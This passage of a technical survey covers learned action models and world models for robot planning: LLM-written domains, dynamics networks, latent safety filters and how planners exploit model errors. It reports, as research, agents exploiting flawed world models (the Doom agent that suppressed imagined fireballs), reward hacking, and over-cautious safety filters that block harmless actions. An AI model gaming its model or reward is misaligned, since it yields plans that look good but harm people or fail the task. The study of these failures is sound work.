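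Their other form of feedback, landmarks, can catch some omissions. A landmark is a set of actions from which every correct plan must include at least one. In the kettle task, every correct plan must include wait, so the three-step plan that starts a fire would trigger a message, but a plan that waits after putting the towel on the hot burner would not. With GPT-5-mini, the average score over eight domains rose from 54 percent without feedback to 72 percent with landmarks and 68 percent with correct plans, both combined with a search over possible revisions. With the smaller GPT-5-nano, correct plans did better than landmarks. Oswald and colleagues computed the landmarks from the true domain, which someone who needs a new action model doesn't have.

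Action models can also be corrected by trying out the plans they produce. *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose preconditions and effects, executes plans in a simulated or real environment, and revises the proposals after failures. When an action fails, the language model guesses which precondition was missing. In ALFRED, a simulated household, action models that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 wrote in one attempt had F1 scores of 71 and 76 percent against the true entries, yet none of the resulting plans succeeded. PSALM-V reached an F1 of 91 percent and completed 74 percent of the tasks. The method finds preconditions that make an action fail when they are unmet. It would have to start a fire to learn that an action can cause one, and it stops revising once a plan reaches its goal.

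Some language models write programs instead of PDDL. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this approach from using a language model to predict outcomes directly, and notes that other software can inspect and rerun the program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) have a language model write Python functions from the rules of a game and records of a few games played with random moves. The functions list the legal moves and compute the next state and the rewards. Each recorded move becomes a set of automatic tests, and the language model revises the program until the program passes them all or the process reaches a preset limit.

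These tests are stricter than checking whether a search finds a plan. The records list the legal moves at every turn, so a program that allows an illegal move in a recorded position fails. Records of a kitchen, by contrast, seldom list every action that was impossible at each moment. The tests also cover only positions that came up in random play, while a planner may reach others. *Agent2World* (2025), which adds testing agents to such a pipeline, likewise concludes that predicting the next state accurately is not enough for effective planning.

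### Programs that run but describe something else

Most of these experiments have a correct domain to compare with. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, also included situations that reasonable people could model in different ways. They asked language models to write partially observable stochastic games, which extend the MDP to several players who may each see only part of the state. Their 44 scenarios consist of 10 toy environments, 9 games with known rules, 11 open-ended situations with conflicting interests or scarce resources, and 14 cases that depend on cultural norms. They used the toy environments to test the scoring on handwritten models. For the rest, they analyzed 410 first attempts by five language models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

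| Track | Outputs | Passed the mechanical audit | Mean structural F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 135 | 134 | 0.366 |
| Open-ended situations | 135 | 104 | 0.432 |
| Cultural cases | 140 | 125 | 0.553 |

The mechanical audit checks that a model runs and is internally consistent, for instance that its probabilities sum to 1. The structural score for games compares the first three moves of the output with those of a handwritten reference, ignoring differences in names. Its F1 combines precision with coverage, a form of recall that measures how much of the reference structure the output reproduces. The other two tracks compare features more loosely, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those for games.

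Only 28 of the 134 working game models matched the reference exactly. The median F1 was 0.178, so a minority of very good matches pulled up the mean. The main structural error was extra structure rather than missing structure, since precision was lower than coverage for all five language models. This was clearest for Claude Opus 5, whose 27 game models all passed the audit but had a mean precision of 0.14. In one bidding game, it added bids that the instructions had ruled out, and its game model grew to 101 states. Added moves can also make a model permissive, because a planner may choose a bid that the real game forbids.

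Omission was still common in the games. Mean coverage ranged from 0.31 to 0.56, and for Qwen it was almost the same as precision. In the open-ended situations, omission became the main error for four of the five language models, whose precision was between 0.77 and 0.86 but whose coverage was only between 0.21 and 0.38. Claude Opus 5 again added more than it left out. The games and the open-ended situations probably differ because the rules of a game state most of what the action model needs to include, while an open-ended description leaves the writer to think of the people and consequences that matter.

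The cultural cases had two versions, one of which named the country. Naming it barely changed the automated scores for content, but it changed the structure of what most language models wrote. In one case, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. When the prompt set the case in India, Llama wrote a model with two steps from analyzing the evidence to taking action. When the prompt set it in a Native American context in the United States, Llama wrote the process as a chain of 16 states. Djaffal and colleagues do not call this bias, because nobody has yet judged which differences the scenarios justify. But any safety measure based on which outcomes are reachable, including rewards for keeping future tasks achievable, could change with how the prompt labels the setting.

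A low structural score doesn't always mean a model is wrong. A model loses points if it divides a situation into finer states than the reference does, and three of the ten handwritten toy models scored only 0.68 to 0.78 for similar reasons. On some games all five language models scored poorly, which may mean the rules allow several reasonable models. The language models' reasoning was also switched off for the game prompts.

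Djaffal and colleagues planned to have people mark which features each model must, may or must not include, but had not yet done so. Their content scores therefore come from automated checklists, which all 135 game outputs passed, including the one that failed the mechanical audit. They also did not run a planner on the generated models, so it is unknown how many of the mismatches would lead to a bad plan.

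## Learned dynamics in model-based reinforcement learning

A person can read and correct the entries in an action model written in PDDL or Python. In model-based reinforcement learning, the action model is usually a neural network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, often together with the reward. This dynamics network, along with any networks that process its inputs and outputs, forms a world model. The network stores what it has learned about kettles and burners in millions of numerical weights. It has no explicit list of preconditions and effects, but it can make the same wrong predictions as a written model that is missing one.

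### How a dynamics network learns

The training data are triples (s, a, s′), the same form that learners of symbolic models extract from traces. An optimizer adjusts the weights θ to bring the predicted next state closer to the recorded one, for instance by reducing the mean squared error over N triples:

```
loss(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖f_θ(s, a) − s′‖²
```

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) instead train networks that output the mean and variance of a normal distribution for each number in the next state. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded outcomes under these distributions, so the networks can also represent how much an outcome varies.

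When the observations are camera images, predicting every pixel takes a lot of computation, and most pixels don't matter for the task. Most current systems therefore have an encoder, a network that compresses each observation into a shorter list of numbers called the latent state. The dynamics network then predicts the next latent state. In the Dreamer family of systems, a decoder redraws the image from the latent state, so the encoder must keep the information needed to do this. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) have no decoder. Their training compares the predicted latent state with the encoder's output for the actual next image. The two could match perfectly if the encoder gave every image the same latent state, so the loss includes a term that keeps latent states spread out.

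In a world model, the latent state takes the place of the facts that people choose for a PDDL domain. The training loss determines what the encoder keeps in that state, and nobody can read the result directly.

### Imagined experience and search

A dynamics network can generate training data for a policy. Starting from a recorded state, the policy selects an action and the network predicts the next state and reward. These two steps repeat to produce a sequence called a rollout. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on many rollouts as if they were real experience. After training, the policy can act without the network.

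The agent can also use the network to choose each action as it runs, a method called model predictive control (MPC). A planner proposes several action sequences, predicts the total reward of each, and improves the most promising ones. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. In TD-MPC2, a widely used system, the planner tests 512 sequences of three actions and refines them six times. Spieler and Behnke (2026) calculate in *Dream-MPC* that this takes 9,216 network predictions for every action. A second network estimates the value of the final state, which is the reward likely to follow after the third step.

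Richard Sutton's Dyna (1990), an early system that learned from imagined experience, used one-step rollouts. MBPO, by Janner and colleagues, extended them to a few steps. It starts each rollout from a real recorded state, because small errors accumulate when a network's predictions become its next inputs. PlaNet (2019) searched over actions in a latent space learned from images, and Dreamer (2020) replaced the search with a policy trained on latent rollouts. TD-MPC (2022) and its successor TD-MPC2 combine the two approaches by using a learned policy to generate some of the action sequences that the planner refines.

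All these systems normally alternate between training and collecting new data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to play the video game Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings. Its policy first imitated human players and then improved entirely on imagined rollouts. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practicing in the game itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey with later updates, puts the data set at 2,500 hours of video and attributes the success to a more expressive world model and more diverse data. Training from recordings is attractive for robots because a half-trained robot can break things, but it also means that the policy never tries out a wrong prediction in the real environment before training ends.

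Dream-MPC (2026) is a search method that takes five action sequences from a learned policy and adjusts each one by following the gradient of the predicted reward. This requires only 15 network predictions per action.

### Gaps that a low average error hides

Suppose the household robot learns from recordings in which people heat only full kettles. The network has no example of an empty kettle, so it has to generalize from full ones and will probably predict hot water. In a symbolic model, this error would be a missing precondition. A missing effect can arise the same way. A network that copies the burner's temperature from input to output fits the three kettle traces as well as one that always predicts a hot burner.

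Engineers usually test a network on recordings held back from training. If nobody ever heated an empty kettle, the held-back recordings don't include that case either, so a wrong prediction about it adds nothing to the average error. To measure the error when a policy moves away from the data, Janner and colleagues trained a network on one policy's experience and tested it on later versions of that policy. The error grew as the policies diverged, though more slowly when the network had more training data.

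*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) studied the effect on a larger scale. Hansen and Wang trained a world model similar to Dreamer 4, with 350 million weights, on 200 simulated control tasks and compared its rollouts with recordings from the simulators. They call a prediction a hallucination if it looks plausible but departs from the real dynamics. Hallucinations were concentrated in states that the training data rarely covered. In Pong, for example, the ball could jump back into play when a player scored.

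Some rollouts barely responded to the actions. Hansen and Wang tested for this by shuffling actions among recordings, and counted the actions as ignored if the prediction error rose by less than 10 percent. A planner that uses such predictions effectively has a model in which actions have no effects. Part of the cause was an uneven data set, in which the 20 tasks with the most images supplied 26 percent of them and the 20 with the fewest supplied 0.7 percent. Further training that sampled every task equally made the predictions more sensitive to actions and the rollouts more accurate.

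A network can also lose an outcome that is in the data. Suppose a towel on a hot burner catches fire in 1 of every 100 recorded cases, and nothing in the recorded state distinguishes that case from the others. If fire counts as 1 and no fire as 0, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, 0.01. No kitchen is ever in that state, and any program that rounds the number will read it as no fire. For a fire with probability p, the two losses are:

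```
always predict 0:       p
predict the average p:  p(1 − p) = p − p²
```

Ignoring the fire therefore raises the loss by only p², or 0.0001 here. A network that outputs a mean and a variance does little better. Its best normal distribution has mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.1, so a value of 1 is about ten standard deviations from the mean and practically never appears in a rollout.

World models such as Dreamer 4 generate one definite outcome at a time instead of averaging possible outcomes, so a fire can appear in 1 rollout out of 100. But a planner that checks only a few rollouts will usually miss it. A policy may also learn little from it. Dreamer 4's policy update uses only whether a rollout went better or worse than expected, not by how much, so 99 rollouts that save a little time could outweigh one that ends in a fire.

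Averaging over an image can also hide an error. *MEND* (2026) examines world models whose latent state is a grid, with one part for each patch of the scene, and finds that hallucinations are local and become more concentrated as they grow. A flame on a burner might occupy only a few patches, so if the model missed it, correct predictions of the walls and cupboards would still keep the average error low.

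### Variables that the encoder discards

The counterpart of a missing variable is a feature of the world that the latent state doesn't represent. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) cites a real case in which a robotaxi failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving.

In a JEPA, discarding a variable need not cause any prediction error. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, proved this for linear systems. They consider unstable directions, in which a small deviation grows until a controller corrects it, and show that training can reach its lowest possible loss while the encoder discards all of them. A system with two variables illustrates the argument:

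```
u′ = 1.2u + a
v′ = 0.5v + a
```

Suppose the encoder keeps only v, so the latent state is z = v. The predictor z′ = 0.5z + a is then exactly right at every step. If v is normally distributed, rescaling it also satisfies the term that keeps latent states spread out. But if u starts at 0.01 and v at 0, a controller that receives only z gets no signal that it should act, and after 50 steps u is above 90. The prediction error stays at zero because the encoder removes u from both the prediction and the training target.

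Toso and colleagues then tested JEPAs on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with camera images among the inputs. A controller based on a linear approximation of the learned dynamics failed in all ten trials. The same kind of controller succeeded in all ten after they retrained the world model with a different loss, which requires another network to reconstruct a sequence of actions from the latent states before and after it. However, planners that searched over action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten trials even without the new loss, so the original latent states must have retained some information about the pole. On a simulated walking robot, search didn't make up for the shortcomings of the original training. The robot moved less than a meter on average with that training, 9.15 meters with the new loss, and 14.43 meters when the planner used the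 true simulator.

Training the dynamics network on more data doesn't make up for what the encoder fails to represent. Hansen and Wang collected 50 episodes of random actions for each of ten new tasks. When they retrained only the dynamics network, the predicted images were much less accurate than a copy of the last real frame. When they retrained the encoder and decoder as well, the predictions became more accurate than the copy. Before this retraining, the encoder and decoder could redraw an unfamiliar maze with the ball and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data, so the dynamics network made its predictions for the wrong maze.

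### Wax and rice on a real robot

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) compares a world model's predictions with what happened on a real robot arm. The experiments use safety filters, programs that check a proposed action against the model's predictions and substitute a fallback if the action looks dangerous.

In one task, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax rose above 72°C. Kim and colleagues trained two world models on 180 recorded lifts. One received only color images, which sometimes show that wax has melted but don't show its temperature. The other also received infrared images. The filter that used the infrared model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, and the filter that used the color-only model lifted it in 3.

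The color-only filter intervened, often earlier than necessary, but its fallback policy usually left the pan on the hotplate. In one test recording, the color-only world model predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. The model was missing an effect of lifting the pan, which was the safe action, so the filter could respond to danger but fail to find the action that would avoid it.

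The other task was to keep an opaque bottle from spilling rice. The camera could show a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. The world models learned from 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle. Kim and colleagues then let the arm pour from a full bottle 50 times without interference and recorded the models' predictions. For more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the model that used only color images gave a spill a probability below 20 percent. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

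The two rice models had performed almost equally well on recordings held out for testing. The color-only model correctly classified 98.2 percent of outcomes as safe or unsafe, and the model with touch 98.5 percent. The color-only model wrongly predicted safety in 1.5 percent of cases, and the model with touch in 1.4 percent. Probably few of these test cases began just before a spill, when information on whether the bottle was full mattered most.

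Kim and colleagues improved the wax filter without adding a sensor to the finished system by training the world model to predict infrared images from color images. At run time the model received only color images, yet the new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The encoder's output still contained little information about whether the wax was too hot, so the filter intervened earlier than the one with an infrared camera. The world model had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps, even though it could not estimate how urgent lifting was.

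For the rice, the researchers made the filters more cautious by lowering the predicted probability at which a pour counts as dangerous. Both filters then allowed a spill in 14 percent of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the color-only filter blocked 82 percent of pours, and the filter with touch blocked 40 percent.

### Safe and unsafe states in one cell

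Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how much of this overcaution comes from the latent state. They sort recorded transitions into cells, each containing similar latent states and similar actions, and label each transition as safe or as a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse a hazard only by also refusing every safe transition in the cell. The overlap is the share of safe transitions affected:

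```
overlap = safe transitions in cells that also contain a hazard
          / all safe transitions
```

It is also the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse if it refuses every recorded hazard. For example, a cell with 90 safe transitions and one hazard adds all 90 to the numerator.

Mootz and colleagues compared three safety filter designs in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball to a goal. Each episode had a block in a random place, visible in the camera images but absent from the ball's measured position and velocity. An action was a hazard if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. They recorded 3,000 episodes of random actions. The first filter is a classifier that uses the latent state of an ordinary world model. In the second design, the world model also learns to predict the safety labels,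 while the planner keeps its original model. The third filter has a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels.

They set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2 percent of hazards.

| Filter's latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
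| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2 percent target almost exactly, but the one based on the ordinary world model accepted 15 percent of the hazards caused by the block. It still met the target because most hazards involved walls, whose positions never changed. Without any filter, the planner reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 37 percent of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11 percent in contact with the block. With the separate encoder, wall contacts fell to 6 percent and block contacts to 1 percent.

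To check that the block was the cause, Mootz and colleagues constructed 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The ordinary world model gave the two scenes in each pair almost identical latent states, and its filter never distinguished them. The filter with the separate encoder made the right decision in both scenes for 86 percent of pairs. The separate encoder's latent state had 20 numbers, compared with 192 for the world model, so lack of space doesn't explain why the world model lost information about the block's position.

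The ordinary world model in this experiment included the loss that Toso and colleagues added to preserve unstable directions. That loss protects features that the actions can change, such as the ball's position. The encoder could discard the block, probably because the block never moves and the ball's motion is usually enough to reconstruct the actions. A separate encoder can recover such a feature only if the images contain it, so it would not help with the contents of an opaque bottle seen by a color camera.

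The results come from one maze and one world model, with a single training run for each of the first two designs. The overlap also depends on the number of groups into which the latent states are divided. With twice as many groups, it fell to 84–86 percent for the ordinary world model and 37 percent for the separate encoder, although the large difference remained. Mootz and colleagues gave the safety labels a weight of one in the loss when adding them to the world model's training, and a greater weight might work better.

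### Where predictions held up

Learned dynamics can also be accurate where a planner uses them. Spieler and Behnke tested this on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task of swinging a two-link pendulum upright, with a version of Dream-MPC that uses Dreamer's world model. They compared the total reward that the world model predicted with the total that the agent received. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the 15-step rollouts were short enough to limit errors, and that replanning at every step corrected some of the remaining ones. The agent had also collected data with its own planner during training, so the data probably covered the states it later visited.

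The agreement may not extend to harder tasks. Acrobot has one action dimension and six state dimensions, while Dog Run, a simulated running dog, has 38 and 223. On Dog Run, TD-MPC2's estimates of future reward were too high early in training and too low by the end. Spieler and Behnke also examined a related system, BMPC, on this task and found that episodes with larger estimation errors tended to earn less reward.

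Comparing returns can reveal only errors that affect the reward, so it would miss an unpredicted fire if the reward ignored fires.

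## How planning turns an omission into a harmful plan

A wrong prediction does damage only when someone acts on it, and a planner can favor plans that rely on wrong predictions. Suppose ten plans for a task work, and each takes six steps. The model lacks one precondition, so it also allows an eleventh plan, which skips a necessary step and takes five. A planner that searches for the shortest plan will always choose this faulty one, whereas a random choice would pick it one time in eleven.

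### Why search favors flawed plans

An efficient plan contains only steps that the goal or a later step needs. If the model omits the precondition that makes a step necessary, the plan is still valid under the model without that step, and shorter, so an optimal planner leaves the step out. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) uses this argument to test candidate models. If an example plan is still valid under a candidate model after a step is removed, the example cannot be optimal under that model, which suggests that the model is incomplete.

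Working plans stay valid when a model loses a precondition, so the shortest plan under the weakened model is never longer than the shortest plan that works. If it is shorter, it cannot work. In a maze example from Bhamidipaty and colleagues, the real route to the goal takes seven steps, but the flawed model allows a three-step route through a wall. A missing effect can also create a shortcut if the effect would have been an obstacle, like the hot burner that makes the kitchen robot wait. A shortest-plan search will not select a flawed plan that is longer than a working one, so the same omission may be harmless in one task and lead to a flawed plan in another.

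An invented effect can also lead to a harmful plan. *Representation Learning for Classical Planning from Partially Observed Traces* (2019) describes a model that ARMS learned for Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane. In that model, loading a truck turned the location into an airport. The planner therefore flew planes to the city center, and its plans solved none of the test problems.

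When a planner compares plans by estimated value instead of number of steps, even unbiased errors mislead it. Suppose each plan's estimate is its true value plus a random error, and the errors average zero over all plans. The plan with the highest estimate still tends to have a positive error, because a positive error raises a plan's rank. If all plans are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected error of the top-ranked plan is about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. When the plans are equally good, the only consequence is that the chosen plan is worse than estimated on average, but when they differ, the planner may pass over a better one.

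*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma for self-driving cars. A planner that keeps to maneuvers in its training data can hardly drive better than the drivers who produced that data. To do better, it has to consider maneuvers that competent drivers seldom make, such as braking later, but the model has the least data on these and probably the largest errors.

### An agent that exploited its imagined game

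Researchers use the term "model exploitation" for cases where an algorithm chooses a plan or policy because the model is wrong about it. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives the best-known early example. In its task, set in the video game Doom, the agent has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. A world model learned from recordings of random play to predict the next latent state and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small policy entirely inside this world model.

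In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from shooting at all during some rollouts. If a fireball started to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving a certain way. Neither trick worked in the real game. The policy also received the world model's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber thought made such tricks easier to find.

A setting called temperature controlled how random the world model's predictions were. The table shows average scores for policies trained at different temperatures. A random policy scored 210 in the real game.

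| Temperature | Imagined game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never shot, whatever the agent did. The imagined game in effect had no fireballs, so almost any policy survived and the agent did not need to learn to dodge. Raising the temperature added randomness, which brought the fireballs back and made tricks that exploited the model's errors unreliable. Too much randomness made the game so hard that the agent learned less.

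### Longer searches and worse plans

If a planner exploits errors in its model, a longer search should find more of them to exploit. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested this by executing a planner's current plan after every round of its search. The planner used the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats. In the Wall task, where an agent has to get through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the standard 30-round search.

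To find out why, they executed 50 candidate plans from the same round and compared predicted with true costs. In round 10, the difference in true cost between two candidates was on average 85 percent of the predicted difference, but by round 20 it was only 44 percent. Early in the search, the planner discarded plans that really were worse. Later, the remaining candidates differed more in the size of the model's error than in true cost, so the planner was mostly selecting for that error.

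The error came from faulty training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both, reached a normal validation loss, and predicted changes in position half as large as the real ones. After the researchers corrected the positions and retrained the model, the success rate was 82 percent.

Scores based on the model's predicted states were hardly better than chance at separating the failing plans from working ones, because the planner had optimized both to look as if they reached the goal. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped on Wall but not on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, because the failing plans there combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. Tian and colleagues had more success with a small network that infers the actions from the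 predicted states and penalizes plans whose actions don't match. On Wall, this raised the success rate from 39 to 76 percent without correcting the data. The penalty probably wouldn't help with a hot burner that the latent state doesn't represent, since the actions and the predicted states would still match.

How much a planner loses by exploiting its model varies widely. In seven of the 13 tested combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that the search had solved at some point. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found no evidence that its gradient-based planner exploited the model more than planners that sample actions did. All the planners overestimated their returns by nearly the same amount. In *Do Latent World Models Really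 Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a wider search raised the success rate.

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that search can lower performance even with a highly accurate model, and that correcting overestimated values mattered more than improving the model's accuracy.

### Why imperfect models misrank some policies

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, give model exploitation a formal definition. Let J_T(π) be the value of policy π, the total discounted reward that it would earn on average if the transition model T were correct. For a given reward and set of policies, two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

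```
J_T(π) > J_T(π′)    and    J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)
```

One of the two models can be the true one and the other a learned approximation of it. In the kitchen example, the plan that waits for the burner to cool has a true value of 0.80, and the plan that doesn't wait has a true value of −29.45. A learned model that omits the fire gives the second plan a value of 0.85 and so ranks it above the first.

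Their main theorem is that such reversals are unavoidable on any policy set that contains an open subset. A policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in the set, every policy with slightly different probabilities is also in the set. The two exceptions are a model under which every policy has the same value and a pair of models that rank all policies identically.

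Each model defines a landscape over the policies, where the height at each policy is the value the model gives it. If the uphill directions of the two landscapes differ at some policy, a small step in some direction climbs in one landscape and descends in the other, leading to a policy that one model ranks higher than the starting policy and the other ranks lower. To rule this out, the uphill directions must agree throughout the open set. But the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement on any open set, however small, extends to all policies. The two models then rank all policies identically, which is the second exception.

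The theorem holds even if we consider only the good policies, meaning all those within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. It also holds for policies that are almost deterministic. It covers reward hacking too, in which an agent does well on a flawed reward and badly on the intended one.

The theorem covers only fully observable problems with finitely many states and actions, which leaves out most robots with cameras. It also doesn't cover a planner that chooses from a finite list of fixed plans, as a symbolic planner often does, and nobody has found a general condition that determines whether such a list contains a reversal. It also doesn't show that a planner will find the reversal, or that the reversal matters, since the two policies may differ in value by only a millionth.

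### How far ahead a planner can safely look

To set tiny reversals aside, the same paper calls two models ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies oppositely and both differences in value are greater than ε. Its second main result is a planning horizon within which this cannot happen. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The error of the model is δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states, for whichever state and action makes this difference greatest. The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. The models are not ε-exploitable on any policy set if the effective horizon is at most

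```
H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

ε = 1, δ = 0.01:    H = (2 + √400) / 2 = 11 steps
```

Eleven steps correspond to a discount factor of about 0.91. This isn't a hard cutoff, because later rewards still count, only less.

A two-state example shows that the formula can't be improved. An agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a trap, where it earns nothing forever. In one model, the left action is safe and the right action leads to the trap with probability 0.01. In the other model, the two actions are swapped. At an effective horizon of 11, always choosing the safe action is worth 11 and always choosing the other is worth 11/1.1 = 10. Which action is better therefore depends on the model, and the difference in value is exactly 1. This difference grows with the horizon.

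| Largest model error δ | H for ε = 1 | H for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 10.6 |
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

For small errors, looking ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

The result offers little protection against omissions, because δ depends on the single worst prediction. If a model omits one effect that is certain to occur, such as the burner getting hot, the true next state has probability 1 in reality and 0 in the model. Then δ is 1 and H is only 1 + ε, however accurate the model is elsewhere. A designer can't calculate δ without knowing the true transition probabilities, and recordings that never show the omitted effect will make δ look small.

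The choice of ε also needs care. In the kitchen, rewards range from about −100 to 1, so an ε of 1 on the standard scale corresponds to about 101 points, more than the penalty for a fire. Because both differences must exceed ε, the towel example counts as exploitable only if ε is below 0.05 points. The true difference between the plans is 30.25, but the dangerous plan scores only 0.05 higher in the model, which is enough for a planner to choose it. The proof rules out such a lopsided case within the safe horizon, where the model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most ε and a planner that uses the model therefore loses at most 2ε. Beyond that horizon, a plan that scores slightly higher in the model can be much worse in reality.

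### Why lost value is not the same as harm

These results all measure damage as lost reward. If the designer didn't include fire in the reward, a fire doesn't reduce it, and a plan that starts one can get a perfect return. The table shows the four possibilities, assuming that a burning towel doesn't stop the robot from delivering hot water and a clear counter.

| Fire in the model | Fire in the reward | Plan the robot chooses | Return |
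|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Waits for the burner to cool | As predicted |
| No | Yes | Risks a fire | Far below prediction on average |
| Yes | No | Risks a fire | As predicted |
| No | No | Risks a fire | As predicted |

Only the second row shows model exploitation in the formal sense. In that case, an engineer who compares predicted and actual returns might notice the problem. In the last two rows, the plans rank the same under the learned model as under the true one, because the reward counts only the finished job and the number of steps.

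Value can also be lost without harm. When the Doom agent scored worse than random play, nobody was hurt.

In the third row, the model's forecast includes the fire even though the reward doesn't account for it, so software or a person could still find it by checking the forecast. If both the forecast and the reward omit the fire, neither the forecast nor the return shows it.

### Six routes to an incomplete goal

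Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that learned models make incomplete goals more likely. In the past, the same people usually wrote the model and the goal together, so the goal covered whatever the model could change. With a learned model, the person who sets the goal may know little about what the model contains. Their position paper describes six ways in which this person can end up with a goal that leaves something out:

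1. The model is correct, but the person doesn't realize that a side effect is possible. Someone who asks a robot to cross a room may not think about the vase in its path. Writing the model by hand might have brought the vase to mind.
2. The person understands both the world and the model but not how they correspond, for instance how small an object must be to count as "small".
3. The person doesn't know all the facts in the vocabulary and so can't express the whole goal.
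4. The vocabulary has no fact for the side effect, so the person can't directly ask the planner to avoid it.
5. The model wrongly rules the side effect out, and the person relies on it.
6. The person expects the planner to fill in the gaps with common sense, as another human would.

Only the fourth and fifth routes require an omission in the model, and the other four can occur even with a perfect model. A better goal may not prevent harm through the fifth route, because the planner would still predict that the harmful plan is safe. The sixth may have become more common since 2022, as more people without training in planning give instructions in ordinary language.

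Klassen and colleagues also see an advantage in learned general-purpose models, which might have a very large vocabulary that includes facts nobody thought to put in a goal. A planner could use these facts to detect side effects that its user never mentioned and avoid some of them, for instance by changing as few facts as possible. In their example, a truck leaks oil on its way to a factory. The goal mentions only the factory, but the model also represents the oil and how it blocks a beaver and a raccoon. A planner that takes the animals into account cleans up enough oil to leave them more room to move.

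But the researchers wrote that model by hand and included the oil deliberately. A learner would have to find such facts itself. In experiments by Mootz and colleagues, an encoder lost track of a block because the training loss didn't reward tracking it, which suggests that learners won't find these facts by default. Klassen and colleagues accordingly call for learners that record more effects than a particular task needs. A larger vocabulary would also make the third route more likely, since fewer users would know everything in it.

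### What monitoring and replanning can catch

A robot doesn't have to follow a bad plan to the end. It can compare what happens with what the model predicted and replan when they differ. Planning researchers call this execution monitoring, and robots have used it since the early 1970s.

Replanning often works. In *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026), the experimenters moved objects while a robot was working or made some of its pick-up attempts fail. The robot detected the mismatch and still reached its goal in all ten trials. Replanning also makes up for some model exploitation. On Wall, with searches limited to ten rounds, the first plan succeeded in 54 percent of problems, and allowing a second plan raised the total to 88 percent. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, planning only once lowered the success rate at both of the search budgets compared. On one task, though,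 a single search as large as all the replanning searches combined succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes, while replanning succeeded in 52.

In these cases the robot could observe the deviation and still reach the goal afterward. In the kitchen example, one of these conditions fails. Suppose the robot can sense every fact in its vocabulary and replans with the same model after any mismatch.

| What the model lacks | What the monitor detects | Result |
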